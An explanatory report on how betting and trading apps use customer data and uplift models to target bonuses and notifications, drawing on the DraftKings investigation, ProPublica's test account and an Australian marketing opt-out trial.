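# Personalization in betting and retail trading apps: what it optimizes, what it does to users, and how their welfare is measured

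## How the apps make money and where personalization comes in

Betting apps include sportsbooks, which take bets on sporting events, and online casinos, which offer games such as slots, roulette and blackjack. Many companies let customers use both with one account. Trading apps belong to brokers, which pass customers' orders for shares, cryptocurrency and other assets to a market. All these companies record each customer's deposits, bets or trades, and activity in the app. Personalization is the use of that record to treat customers differently, for example by showing one customer a bet on her usual team and sending another a bonus after two weeks of inactivity.

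Betting and trading apps are both widely used in the United States. *Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026) reports that 39 states have legalized sports betting since the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban in 2018, and cites a 2025 poll in which 22% of Americans had an online sportsbook account. Robinhood, the best-known American trading app, had 28.7 million funded customers and $396 billion in assets on its platform at the end of September 2026 (Pawar, 2026, *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*).

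### Sportsbooks and online casinos

A sportsbook's revenue is the total its customers stake multiplied by its hold, the share of stakes it keeps after paying the winners. The hold comes from the odds. Suppose two customers each stake $110 on opposite sides of an even match, and the winner gets the stake back plus $100. The sportsbook takes in $220, pays out $210 and keeps $10, a hold of about 4.5%. Neither customer sees a fee. The app displays what a winning bet would pay, which makes the operator's cut hard to work out, according to *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief from the Stanford University research group IFDM.

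American sportsbooks kept $16.96 billion of the $166.94 billion that customers staked in 2025. That share, called the hold, was 10.2%. The figures come from the American Gaming Association, the industry's trade body, as cited in SoloAzar's *Reports & Data*. Stakes grew by 11.0% that year and revenue by 22.8%, so the hold must have risen by about a percentage point. Some of that rise may be luck, because the hold depends on the results of games. In the first three quarters of 2022 it went from 6.0% to 7.5% to 10.5%, according to Front Office Sports. *US Gaming Revenue Slips in August as Sportsbook Hold Falls* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a lower hold cut sports betting revenue in August 2026 by 15.6% from a year earlier.

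The hold also depends on what customers bet on. A parlay combines several predictions into one bet that pays only if all of them come true. In the handful of states that publish separate figures, parlays bring in 60–75% of sportsbook revenue on 25–35% of the money staked, according to Stanford IFDM. If we assume the midpoint of each range and an overall hold of 10%, the hold is about 22.5% on parlays and 4.6% on everything else. At those rates, a customer who moves $100 from ordinary bets to parlays loses about $18 more on average.

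Online casinos earn in the same way, except that the rules of each game fix the operator's share and the speed of play matters more. On a slot game that keeps 4% of stakes, someone who deposits $50 and plays ten $1 spins a minute will stake $600 in an hour, mostly by staking winnings again, and will lose $24 on average. US online casinos took $10.74 billion in 2025 by the trade body's count, although only seven states allow them, according to Coyne (2026) in *American Moneyline*.

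Operators give part of this money back as bonuses, and the amounts are large enough to affect their results. At DraftKings, one of the two biggest American operators, gross online casino revenue grew 7% in the third quarter of 2026, but net revenue grew only 2.1%. Promotions absorbed most of the gain, according to *DraftKings iGaming growth slows to 2.1%* (Anderson, 2026). Such a company has good reason to find out which customers a bonus will bring back and which would have played anyway.

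### Brokers

Brokers have more ways to earn. The oldest is the commission, a fee for each trade. Another is the spread, the gap between what a customer pays for an asset and the lower price she could sell it for at the same moment. Brokers also lend money to customers and charge interest, earn interest on uninvested cash, and lend out customers' shares for a fee. Robinhood's *How we make money* lists "rebates from market makers and trading venues" first, followed by most of these sources and a paid subscription.

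Those rebates are better known as payment for order flow. Market makers are trading firms that buy and sell throughout the day and earn the spread between their buying and selling prices. They pay brokers, typically fractions of a cent, to send them customers' orders, as Mathews (2021) explains in *Robinhood IPO puts the secretive practice of ‘payment for order flow’*. Brokers argue that this money pays for commission-free trading, and Robinhood's *Demystifying payment for order flow* (2021) presents it as a benefit to customers. But the payment comes out of the same margin that a market maker could use to give customers slightly better prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined Robinhood $65 million after finding that the company had given up better prices for its customers in return for revenue, according to Morningstar's *Robinhood*. For several years,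 the company's web page on how it made money had left out order-flow payments, then its largest source of revenue, as Loyola University Chicago's *Robinhood Fined $65 Million for Misleading Customers* recounts. The case concerned prices and disclosure and did not establish that Robinhood had pushed anyone to trade more, though a broker that earns on each order gains when customers do.

In the third quarter of 2026, trading brought in $867 million of Robinhood's $1.424 billion in revenue, about 61%. Options produced $399 million of that, shares $121 million and cryptocurrency $120 million, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). An option is a contract that gives the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price before a set date.

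Some brokers sell contracts for difference (CFDs), which are leveraged bets on a price move. A client who puts down $500 for a $10,000 position in a share index loses $200 if the index falls by 2%. The broker can cover itself by taking the same position in the market, and then it earns only the spread and the financing charge. It can also leave the trade uncovered and gain the $200 the client loses, much as a sportsbook keeps a losing bettor's stake.

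A sportsbook's revenue from a customer, before taxes and running costs, equals her net loss, which is what she pays in minus what she gets back, counting bonuses at their cash value. If she bets $1,000 at a 10% hold and uses bonuses worth $20 in cash, her expected net loss is $80, and so is the sportsbook's expected revenue. A model that maximizes this revenue therefore maximizes her net loss, even if its target has another name. Most brokers earn from activity whether the customer wins or loses. They also benefit somewhat when she does well, because a customer with a growing balance generates more interest and stays longer. Showing that a broker's customers are worse off therefore takes evidence about the effects of the extra activity. Sportsbook customers' losses follow directly from the revenue calculation, but whether those losses are a harm remains an open question.

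The industry responds that losses are the price of entertainment, like a movie ticket. That comparison is persuasive when customers know the price, as moviegoers do. In the study behind the Stanford brief, Brown, Grasley and Guido collected the betting histories of 444 people who had bet at least $100 in the previous month. These bettors expected roughly to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar staked. The researchers recruited through online ads and left out light bettors, so the figure does not describe everyone with an account.

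### Recommendation, notification and promotion

Personalization works in three ways. The first is recommendation, which determines which bets, games or assets a customer sees first. On a sportsbook's home screen, this can mean a ready-made parlay built around a favorite player. Sportsbooks keep a larger share of the money wagered on parlays than on other bets, so the choice of what goes at the top is worth a good deal to them. Trading apps have begun to offer similar products. In December 2025, Robinhood announced preset and custom "combos" of contracts on events and a new version of its AI investing assistant, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood closes out strong 2025 with record Q4 Revenues of $1.28 billion*. A preset combo is personalized only when the company chooses which customers see it.

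Operators use notifications to choose when to call a customer back to the app. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, a chapter of a marketing textbook, treats this as one of the main changes when betting moved from buildings to phones. The operator can now start the purchase, for instance by sending a lapsed customer an offer at halftime. Coyne goes further and describes notifications as designed to nudge players toward riskier bets, though her brief does not measure how well they succeed. Many notifications are harmless or useful, such as a warning about a login from a new device or a reminder that a loan against shares is about to come due.

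The third lever is promotion. Companies increasingly use models to decide who gets which bonus and how large it should be. The usual forms are deposit matches, improved odds and bonus bets, which are credits that the customer can stake but not withdraw. A bonus bet is worth less than its face value because the payout normally excludes the stake. A $50 credit on one side of the even match above pays about $45 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of about $23.

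These levers are valuable because a few customers supply most of the money. Sasaki and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal review in which 0.5% of the customers of one major US sportsbook generated more than 70% of its revenue, and a study of the 2023–24 football season in which 60% of football bettors accounted for 1% of revenue. The textbook chapter gets a less extreme result from a simulation of 50,000 bettors with a standard model of repeat purchases, in which the heaviest 5% of active bettors supply 51% of revenue. In the same simulation, a cap on annual losses that affects 1% of bettors reduces the operator's revenue by nearly 12%. Some high spenders are simply rich, but a system that looks for the most valuable customers will search the same group of high spenders as one that looks for customers at risk. Sasaki and colleagues note that sportsbooks already hold the data for either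 purpose.

### Targets and proxies

Objective misalignment occurs when a system optimizes for the target its owner set, but that target departs from the interests of the people it affects. This can happen without malice or malfunction. A model built to maximize deposits over the next thirty days may send some customers offers just after a heavy loss, because that is when they deposit most readily, even if no one at the company chose to pursue losing gamblers.

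We can't judge whether a target departs from users' interests without some way of telling how well off the users are, and no database contains that. Everyone who judges these systems therefore relies on a welfare proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for how well off a user is, such as money lost or a risk score. A proxy can mislead because the same amount affects people differently. A $500 loss, for example, usually matters more to a student than to a surgeon. A measure also tends to become less accurate once someone uses it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, an operator under pressure to show that its customers set deposit limits can invite them all to set a limit of $10,000, which is too high to protect most of them.

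### Problem gambling and compulsive trading

Problem gambling is, broadly, gambling that damages the lives of gamblers or the people around them. The most widely used survey measure is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Respondents answer nine questions about the past twelve months, including whether they have bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back another day to win back losses, or borrowed money to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so the total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, and researchers usually treat 3 to 7 as moderate risk. The PGSI is itself a proxy for welfare, and it relies on honest answers about behavior that many respondents hide.

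Psychiatrists have a separate diagnosis, gambling disorder, which requires a pattern of symptoms and significant distress or impairment. Prevalence estimates depend heavily on the definition used. Stanford IFDM puts severe addiction at 0.4–1.0% of the population, but uses "problem gambling" for any betting that a rational consumer would avoid, which includes far more people. Sasaki and colleagues cite a survey in which 17% of traditional sports bettors reported problematic behavior. They add that people often move in and out of risk around a losing streak or a bad month, so a single survey score may miss someone whose worst period is still ahead.

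The American diagnostic manual does not list compulsive trading as a disorder of its own. Researchers have reworded gambling questions for traders, and a Korean team published a Stock Addiction Inventory in 2016, but no such scale has the Problem Gambling Severity Index's long record in national surveys or a cut-off that regulators accept. A day trader who doubles his position to recover a loss clearly resembles a gambler, but it is much harder to say how many such traders there are. Studies of trading apps mostly measure risk, turnover and returns instead.

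### Sports bets inside brokerage apps

Event contracts have recently joined betting and trading, which could previously be treated as similar but separate industries. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. Someone who pays 60 cents for a contract on a home win gains 40 cents if the home team wins and loses the 60 cents if it does not. On an exchange, another trader takes the opposite side, and the platform earns a fee instead of keeping what the customer loses.

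Robinhood's customers traded 13.6 billion of these contracts in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In the third quarter they traded 16.4 billion, which brought Robinhood $173 million in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026). That was more than the company earned from either shares or cryptocurrency. It works out to about one cent per contract, or 2% of the price of a 50-cent contract, well below a typical sportsbook's hold. The total cost to customers can be higher, because ordinary customers as a group also lose whatever professional traders win from them.

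The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees these markets, describes event contracts as a way either to offset an economic risk or to take a position on an outcome. But sport supplies 89% of the fee revenue of Kalshi, one of the two leading exchanges, and few people who buy a contract on a football game have an economic risk tied to the score. The investment firm Bernstein, cited by Stanford IFDM, estimates that Kalshi and its rival Polymarket handled $61 billion in trades from January to April 2026, compared with $51 billion in all of 2025. These totals count a contract each time it changes hands, so they are not comparable with the $167 billion that Americans staked at sportsbooks.

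Because the contracts fall under federal oversight, platforms offer them nationwide, including in states that forbid sports betting, although Robinhood warns that litigation or new law could change this. DraftKings and its main competitor FanDuel have responded by opening their own prediction markets. It is unclear how many bettors have moved. According to SoloAzar's *U.S. Gaming Revenue Growth Amid Sports Betting Contraction in Q2 2026* (2026), the American Gaming Association reported the first fall in sports betting revenue outside the pandemic for the second quarter of 2026, and in the same release drew attention to the tax revenue states lose to untaxed prediction markets. But the association represents companies that compete with those markets, and revenue can fall when bettors win more than usual, even if no customers leave. On the brokerage side, Bill Birmingham, head of research at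 REX Financial, told Reuters that prediction markets were becoming a second outlet for the same core of active traders. If he is right, the customers who see football contracts in a brokerage app are largely those who already traded the most.

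## Finding out what the system is built to maximize

An operator that offers bonuses has to decide which customers are worth the money. Marketers usually do this with uplift modeling, which estimates how much more each customer will spend because of an offer. Any industry can use the method, but in betting the calculation determines much of what happens to customers, regardless of the company.

### How uplift modeling works

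When targeting bonuses, an operator wants to know how much a bonus changes a customer's betting. Choosing customers who are likely to bet after receiving one wastes money, because many of them would have bet just as much anyway. The same customer cannot both receive and not receive an offer in the same week, so the company compares a group that received the offer with a group that did not.

Suppose an online casino begins by running an experiment on 200,000 customers. It tosses a coin for each one and gives a bonus only to those who get heads. The choice is random because staff would probably pick heavy players, who would lose more than everyone else even if the bonus had no effect. The casino then adds up the revenue from each customer over a set period, such as thirty days.

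Analysts next train one model on the customers who got the bonus and another on those who did not. Both models predict revenue from what the company knew beforehand, such as recent deposits, favorite games and days since the last visit. Call all that information x. The company can now make two predictions for any customer, including one who took no part in the experiment. It takes the difference between them and subtracts the cost of the offer:

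gain(x) = E[revenue | offer, x] − E[revenue | no offer, x] − cost

E is the expected value, or average, and the vertical bar means "given". Revenue is measured before subtracting bonuses, because otherwise the formula would subtract the bonus twice. The company ranks its customers by gain and sends offers from the top of the list down, until the gain reaches zero or the budget runs out.

The difference is hard to estimate because gambling results vary so much. If customers' monthly losses have a standard deviation of $500, comparing two groups of 1,000 people gives a standard error of about $22 for the average effect, which is too large to detect a bonus that adds $3. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about $2. An operator can also remove much of the luck by using each customer's stakes multiplied by the hold instead of actual losses.

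A careful company keeps withholding offers from a random group of customers after it starts using the model. If the model ranks customers correctly, the gap in revenue between customers with and without offers will be widest among those it scores highest. An outsider could also use these records to measure how much more customers lost because of the offers.

### What the ranking does to customers

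Take an offer that costs $8 and two customers who would respond to it differently.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses without the offer | $20 | $60 |
| Expected losses with the offer | $23 | $100 |
| Extra losses | $3 | $40 |
| Cost of the offer | $8 | $8 |
| Company's gain | −$5 | $32 |

The company sends the offer to B. She loses $40 more than she otherwise would and receives a bonus worth $8, so she ends up $32 worse off. A doesn't get the offer, though he would have come out $5 ahead because the bonus is worth more to him than his extra losses.

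Ranking customers by how much the company gains from sending them a bonus offer also ranks them by how much the offer increases their net losses. If L₁ and L₀ are a customer's expected losses with and without the offer, before bonuses, and c is the cash value of the bonus, the company gains L₁ − L₀ − c. The customer's net loss, which counts the bonus in her favor, goes from L₀ to L₁ − c, so it rises by the same amount. Even if its model has no information about addiction, a company that sends the offer only when it expects a gain will send it only to people it expects to be financially worse off as a result, and withhold it from everyone it expects to be better off.

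The equality holds only if the bonus is worth as much to the customer as it costs the company. That is roughly true of betting credits but not of a courtside seat, which an operator may get cheaply from a team it sponsors. Taxes and payment fees also make the two figures differ, and the calculation ignores anything that happens after the thirty days. A net loss of $32 also doesn't prove that B was harmed. She may have enjoyed the extra play and thought it worth the price, or she may have regretted it the next day, and the model's score would be the same either way.

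The result changes for a broker that earns a fee on each trade. Suppose it makes 50 cents per trade and sends alerts that cost almost nothing. One customer responds with twenty small purchases of an index fund, and another with six options trades that lose her $150 on average. The broker gains $10 from the fund buyer and $3 from the options trader, so the fund buyer ranks higher. He may even benefit from the alerts if his money would otherwise have sat idle. Ranking these customers by the broker's gain ranks them by extra trades, and doesn't show who loses money or how much. Real brokers earn more on some products than on others, so a model that maximizes revenue tends to favor the most profitable products. A CFD broker that doesn't hedge its clients' positions gains when they lose, as a sportsbook does.

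### The DraftKings investigation

The New York Times published the most detailed public account of such a system, an investigation of DraftKings, on September 19, 2026. The investigation drew on interviews with about 40 former employees and on internal research documents and messages, according to the Chinese-language news report *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估* (方, 2026). Several of the former employees spoke under their own names, and the sports website Defector quotes them at length in *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026).

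*NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a 2023 model for DraftKings' online casino that ranked players by how much they would lose per promotion. The company steered bonuses toward the top scorers. Data scientists had trained the model on historical data, and Jayden Butts, a data analyst, was responsible for testing it on real customers. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to produce a score that staff called "elasticity". In economics, elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to a change in price, and a bonus works much like a price cut. DraftKings treated customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. Butts told the Times that the core question was whether a customer would "give us more than we're giving them", and that if so, the answer was to "open the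 floodgates".

His description is close to the gain formula, but taken literally, it would qualify any customer whose losses exceed the value of the bonus. That would include Customer A, whose $23 in losses is more than the $8 offer, even though the company loses money by sending it to him. The name "elasticity" suggests that DraftKings looked at the change in behavior instead, which would rule A out. In either case, the score rises with the losses the company expects, and nothing in the former employees' description suggests that DraftKings factored in what those losses would mean to the customer.

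Defector, citing the Times, reports that casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates. Expected losses are also easiest to calculate for casino games, because each game has a fixed hold.

A company using a model like this could still protect some customers by taking people at risk off the list before sending anything. Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that customer targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and said they were told in response not to put protections in place.

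DraftKings staff had also tried to predict which customers were at risk. Jake Shannin, who worked on one of these projects, said his team found that even simple rules were better than guessing at identifying customers who would later need an intervention. In early 2025, the team was ready to present its model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gaming officer, but the presentation was canceled on the day of the meeting. Two former employees said DraftKings shelved two other attempts to build similar models.

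Kalani told the Times that company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling, because "it wasn't evidence-based" and the existing system was a better method. This is consistent with Shannin's account, since a model can beat guessing and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. But the accuracy it needs depends on what the company does with the score. Closing an account on weak evidence is a serious step, whereas a customer left off a bonus list by mistake loses a small credit, and if she is like B, she saves money. DraftKings relied on predictions to decide who should get bonuses, and it could have tried using them to decide whom to leave out.

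The former employees' account is fairly strong on the main points, although former employees can hold grudges and each of them saw only part of the company. Butts worked on the model himself, the Times had documents as well as interviews, and Kalani confirmed the decision against predicting harm. She also did not deny that the targeting tools exist, but said they were no different from those other companies use to market their products. The testimony cannot establish whether DraftKings still uses the 2023 model or how much more its customers lost because of it. The company probably has figures on the losses, since Butts tested the model on real customers.

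### The company's answers and the regulators' inquiries

方 reports that DraftKings rejects any suggestion that its marketing is unfair or targets customers improperly. Kalani's comparison with other companies is accurate about the technique, since a shoe store can rank its customers with the same formula. But when the store's offer works, the customer gets a pair of shoes, so the store's gain is not simply her loss. In a casino she gets only the experience of playing. The defense therefore depends on Kalani's other argument, that customers who bet within their means are paying for fun. To rely on that argument, DraftKings would have to know which of its customers are betting within their means, and it cannot learn this from an elasticity score.

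In November, DraftKings replied to three Democratic members of Congress about its use of AI and its VIP program. It denied targeting people who are likely to lose but withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). The denial is hard to interpret for an online casino, where the odds make nearly every regular player likely to lose, but it is more informative for a sportsbook, where a few skilled bettors win over time. A table of bonus spending by customers' past and expected losses would help considerably in testing the denial.

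Massachusetts, where DraftKings has its headquarters, opened an inquiry within a week of the Times report. Jordan Maynard, who chairs the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, told its executive director to ask DraftKings about the details and to review how all sportsbooks in the state use AI. The review is to be a survey of every licensed operator, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*. Commissioner Paul Brodeur called the report disturbing. He also pointed out that similar technology is common in consumer businesses, and that Massachusetts is one of the few states, perhaps the only one, whose gambling rules mention AI.

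The commission already had its own AI working group. Its agenda for November 6, 2025 lists an update from that group and a University of Nevada, Las Vegas report on AI and identifying players at risk (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, 2025). According to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026), the inquiry was still open on October 2, 2026, and Maine's regulators were also monitoring the company's use of AI at that time. No findings appear to have come out by early December.

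Louisiana's regulator put off renewing DraftKings' permit until February 2027 and granted a four-month extension, partly because of AI and partly because state police were still checking the company's large shareholders (Tupikova, 2026, *Louisiana Gives DraftKings a Four-Month Extension, Not a Renewal*). DraftKings also faces a proposed class action over its targeting, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*.

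### FanDuel and lapsed customers

The day after the Times story, CBS News published *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*, in which a former FanDuel employee said the company used customer data to find people taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also said FanDuel did not cut off problem gamblers, and recalled colleagues who knew what they should do but did not want to slow customers down.

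An uplift model is likely to select lapsed customers. Someone who has stopped betting will bring in almost nothing without an offer, so nearly everything she loses after one is new revenue. If an $8 offer raises her expected losses from zero to $25, the company gains $17. If the same offer raises a regular customer's expected losses from $60 to $80, it gains only $12. The company can see from its records that the lapsed customer stopped, but usually not why. She may have lost interest when the football season ended, or she may be trying to quit.

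Joe Maloney, president of the industry's Sports Betting Alliance, told CBS that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel customers can set their own limits on bets and deposits. This responds to the charge that FanDuel does not protect people, though it leaves customers to protect themselves, and it does not address the claim about people on a break. The evidence on FanDuel is thinner than the evidence on DraftKings because it comes from one former employee. An investigator would want to see the mailing lists, above all to check whether FanDuel removed customers who had used a formal tool to stop playing.

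### VIP programs

The customers who bring in the most money get personal attention as well as automated offers. A VIP program sorts them into tiers with rising rewards and assigns many of them a host, an employee who keeps in touch and can give them betting credits. Since a very small share of customers can supply most of a sportsbook's revenue, an operator can afford to spend a lot on each of them. The journalist Danny Funt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that perks have included throwing the first pitch at a baseball game and playing on an NBA court. He thinks the purpose is to make customers see the host as a friend, so that those who consider cutting back on betting face losing a friend as well as the perks.

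The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) describes a customer named Fischer who lost repeatedly for nearly a year and ran up six-figure debts. She told at least one company that she had a problem and could not stop. Meanwhile, gambling companies tracked her betting and gave her bonus credits, and VIP representatives sent her encouragement and gifts.

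*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026), an article from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reports that DraftKings customers who make riskier bets rise through the status tiers faster. An investigator can learn what the company wants from its customers by looking at the rules for earning status, which anyone who joins can observe. Parlays are risky, and the company keeps an unusually large share of the money bet on them, so a rule that rewards risk probably tracks expected revenue quite well.

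The article follows Joe Early, a restaurant manager who reached the second-highest tier. Soon after he joined, a DraftKings representative invited him three times to try the VIP program. Over two years he bet more than $1 million and lost more than $100,000, or about a tenth of what he staked. That is close to the average American hold of 10.2%, so his losses seem to reflect how much he bet rather than unusually bad luck. He crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to spot potential problem gamblers, and the company sent him nearly 300 messages about responsible gaming. Early doesn't remember them interrupting his betting and says he was getting many promotions at the same time.

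His case and Fischer's show that a company can reward and warn the same person. But reporters look for people whose gambling went badly, so we cannot tell from these stories how many VIPs have had similar experiences.

### ProPublica's test account

ProPublica also tried a more controlled approach. Its reporter Jake Pearson spent ten weeks betting like a problem gambler on DraftKings and FanDuel, with a budget of more than $20,000 (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026, *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment*). He raised his stakes, bet at all hours and chased losses with bigger bets. Addiction specialists, recovering gamblers and professional bettors advised him, according to ProPublica's *Our Reporter Spent 10 Weeks Gambling on DraftKings* (2026).

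*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes a ten-week test in which Pearson lost $10,000 on DraftKings. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, and the next day the company invited him to a tryout for its VIP program. He received a tennis promotion during a two-hour session in which he placed 64 bets. One weekend he played 500 rounds of blackjack, about half of all his bets in the test. He had lost thousands of dollars by the time DraftKings showed him his first responsible gaming prompt, which it did because the law required it.

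The news site Novaknown gives a timeline of the VIP offers in *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026). The VIP tryout lasted three weeks and included weekly promotions. By the end, Pearson had deposited $5,800 and had a personal host. On May 7 the app showed him a responsible gaming video, and a few hours later it promoted rapid bets on single turns at bat in baseball. In June he took a three-day cool-off, a voluntary pause that stopped him from logging in. Less than a week after it ended, he offered to deposit $5,000, and his host added $1,250 in credits.

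The size of that offer makes commercial sense. If the credits worked like an ordinary bonus bet on an even match, they were worth about $570 in cash. At a hold of 10%, DraftKings would earn that back once Pearson had staked about $5,700. That is little more than betting his deposit once, and most bettors stake their winnings again. Whether the credits were profitable also depends on what he would have staked without them, which the host could not observe.

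DraftKings told Pearson that it had sent him 32 responsible gaming notices, including emails sent to all customers. Kalani said the system had worked as intended, that Pearson's activity had not triggered a manual review, and that nobody should draw conclusions about other customers from one account. She added that DraftKings closes accounts based on betting history alone "all the time", but the company would not say how many.

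She is right about the limits of a single account. DraftKings may have invited Pearson because he was chasing losses, because he was staking a lot, or because it invites many new customers in their second week. To tell these explanations apart, ProPublica would need to compare his account with others that staked just as much without chasing losses. Ten testers who chased losses and ten who didn't, each losing as much as Pearson did, would cost $200,000, and groups that small would reveal only large differences. The test also cannot show how often DraftKings intervenes when real customers bet this way.

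Still, outsiders learned from Kalani's reply that a customer can lose $10,000 in ten weeks while deliberately showing the signs of problem gambling, and DraftKings' system will not pass the account to a person for review. Some customers can afford such a loss, but nothing suggests that the company checked whether Pearson could.

### What brokers' models target

Little is publicly known about what brokers' personalization models optimize. Brokers report their revenue by product, their customer numbers and the assets they hold. These figures show how a broker earns money, but not how it decides which customer gets which alert. No one seems to have published an investigation of a broker comparable to the one of DraftKings.

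A broker's model might be built to maximize new deposits, subscriptions, trades or opened notifications, so we can't fill this gap by assuming that every broker maximizes trades. Each target would affect customers differently. A customer who deposits more could be saving more, or she could be putting her rent money into options. A model that maximizes opened notifications might send mostly news about shares with sudden price swings, if those are the alerts people open. It could then steer customers toward volatile shares even though trading was never the target, and the broker could truthfully deny that it optimizes for trading.

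### Comparing the ways of finding out

Outsiders have four main ways to learn what a system maximizes, and each gives access to different facts.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff testimony | The target, the reasons for it, and safeguards that managers turned down | Whether the system is still in use, or its effect on customers today |
| Test accounts | Exactly what one customer received, and what she had done just before | Why she received it, or how many others do |
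| Customers' own data | Real bets and messages side by side, for many people | The target, or the treatment of customers who did not share their data |
| Regulators' demands | The target, the exclusion rules and the results of experiments, for all customers | Anything the regulator does not ask for or cannot verify |

Customers' own data is the least developed of these sources in the United States. ProPublica now asks people who bet with DraftKings or FanDuel to download their histories with a browser extension and share them. European privacy law gives people the right to request the personal data a company holds about them, which can include scores and marketing categories. People who share their data are probably unhappier with the apps than most customers, so their data is a poor guide to averages. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing the same person at different times,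 for example by checking whether she gets more promotions after heavy losses. They still have to account for the timing of big games, because operators may promote more around them, when people also bet and lose more.

Only a regulator can get a full account of what a system is built to maximize, and only by asking precise questions. An operator reveals almost nothing when it tells a survey that it uses machine learning to personalize offers. The regulator should ask for the exact quantity the model predicts, the period it covers and the list of customers the company excludes from offers. It should also ask for the randomized tests the company ran before deploying the model, with the change in net losses for each level of the score. A company that has done uplift modeling properly must have run such tests, so it cannot easily say that the effect of its offers on customers' losses is unknown.

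## Testing whether betting offers and notifications increase losses

Customers who receive many offers bet more than customers who receive few, but this would be true even if the offers had no effect, because operators send their best offers to the people who already bet the most. *Big Data and Marketing Analytics in Gaming* (Nair, Misra and colleagues, 2013), co-written by a president of the casino company MGM Resorts, describes this practice and reports that some customers have come to treat promotions as a condition of playing at all. The sports calendar creates a similar correlation between messages and betting. Betting operators interviewed for *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the government partnership Gambling Research Australia, said they send more messages before weekends and major events,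 when people bet more anyway.

### Ways to separate cause from correlation

The best design withholds offers from a random group of customers and compares them with customers who get offers, as in uplift modeling. Account records show exactly what each customer staked and lost. Technology companies call this an A/B test. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that users don't know which version they are getting. They therefore can't change their behavior to suit the experiment. But only an operator can run such a test, and it has little reason to publish the results.

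Researchers without access to an operator can run an opt-out trial, in which they ask a random group of bettors to unsubscribe from marketing. The trial can cover every company a person bets with. But participants know what they have been asked to do, and some won't unsubscribe.

By surveying the same people repeatedly, researchers can compare days when a bettor receives many messages with days when she receives few. This removes the influence of stable traits such as income, but not of daily changes such as a big game.

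A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange, such as a ban on betting texts in one state but not its neighbor. Researchers can follow whole populations for years this way, but other changes at the same time may affect the results. Studies of US legalization use this design to measure the effect of legal betting as a whole, not the effect of offers.

### The Australian opt-out trial

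Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first field experiment on direct marketing and gambling harm, reported in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*. They recruited Australians who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and said they were willing to give up direct marketing for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, balanced by age, gender and PGSI category. They asked one group to unsubscribe from the emails, texts, notifications and calls of every operator they used and to send proof, such as a screenshot. The control group continued to receive marketing.

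The analysis covers 227 people, 96 who opted out and 131 controls. About half were at moderate risk or worse on the PGSI. In the second half of August 2023, participants received seven surveys, one every 48 hours. Each survey asked how many bets they had placed, how much they had staked, and which of ten harms their betting had caused in the previous two days. The harms included distress about betting, more credit card debt and less time with people they cared about.

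| Average per 48 hours | Controls | Opted out | Difference | Model estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 1.78 | 1.37 | −23% | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |
| Money staked, Australian dollars | 26.50 | 16.20 | −39% | −0.53 (−0.84 to −0.21) |
| Harms reported, out of ten | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% | −0.22 (−0.36 to −0.07) |

The averages leave out the highest and lowest 10% of values. The confidence intervals come from a separate model, which compresses large values so that a few heavy bettors don't dominate. They are therefore not intervals around the percentages. If we reverse the compression and hold the control group's estimate fixed, the intervals correspond to falls of roughly 10–55% in bets, 25–70% in money staked and 20–75% in harms. The reductions are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but their size is very uncertain.

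People in the trial who opted out of marketing from every company at once bet less. This is some evidence against the common industry argument that marketing mainly moves customers from one company to another, because switching companies would not by itself change how much they bet overall.

The trial's "spend" outcome is the amount staked, not the amount lost. Over the two weeks, controls staked about A$72 more than the people who opted out. If bookmakers keep 10% of stakes, that comes to about A$7 in extra losses. The offers controls received could offset this, since a single A$20 bonus bet on an even match is worth about A$9. The trial therefore doesn't establish that marketing raised the average bettor's net loss, even if it raised betting and harm.

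### Dropout and other weaknesses

The most serious problem arose after random assignment. The counts in the journal article and the 2024 report together imply that the researchers assigned 250 people to opt out and 150 to the control group. The researchers then removed the 151 people in the opt-out group who never sent proof that they had opted out. Controls did not have to do anything comparable to stay in the trial. The trial therefore compares the 40% of the opt-out group who completed a tedious task with controls who were not selected this way.

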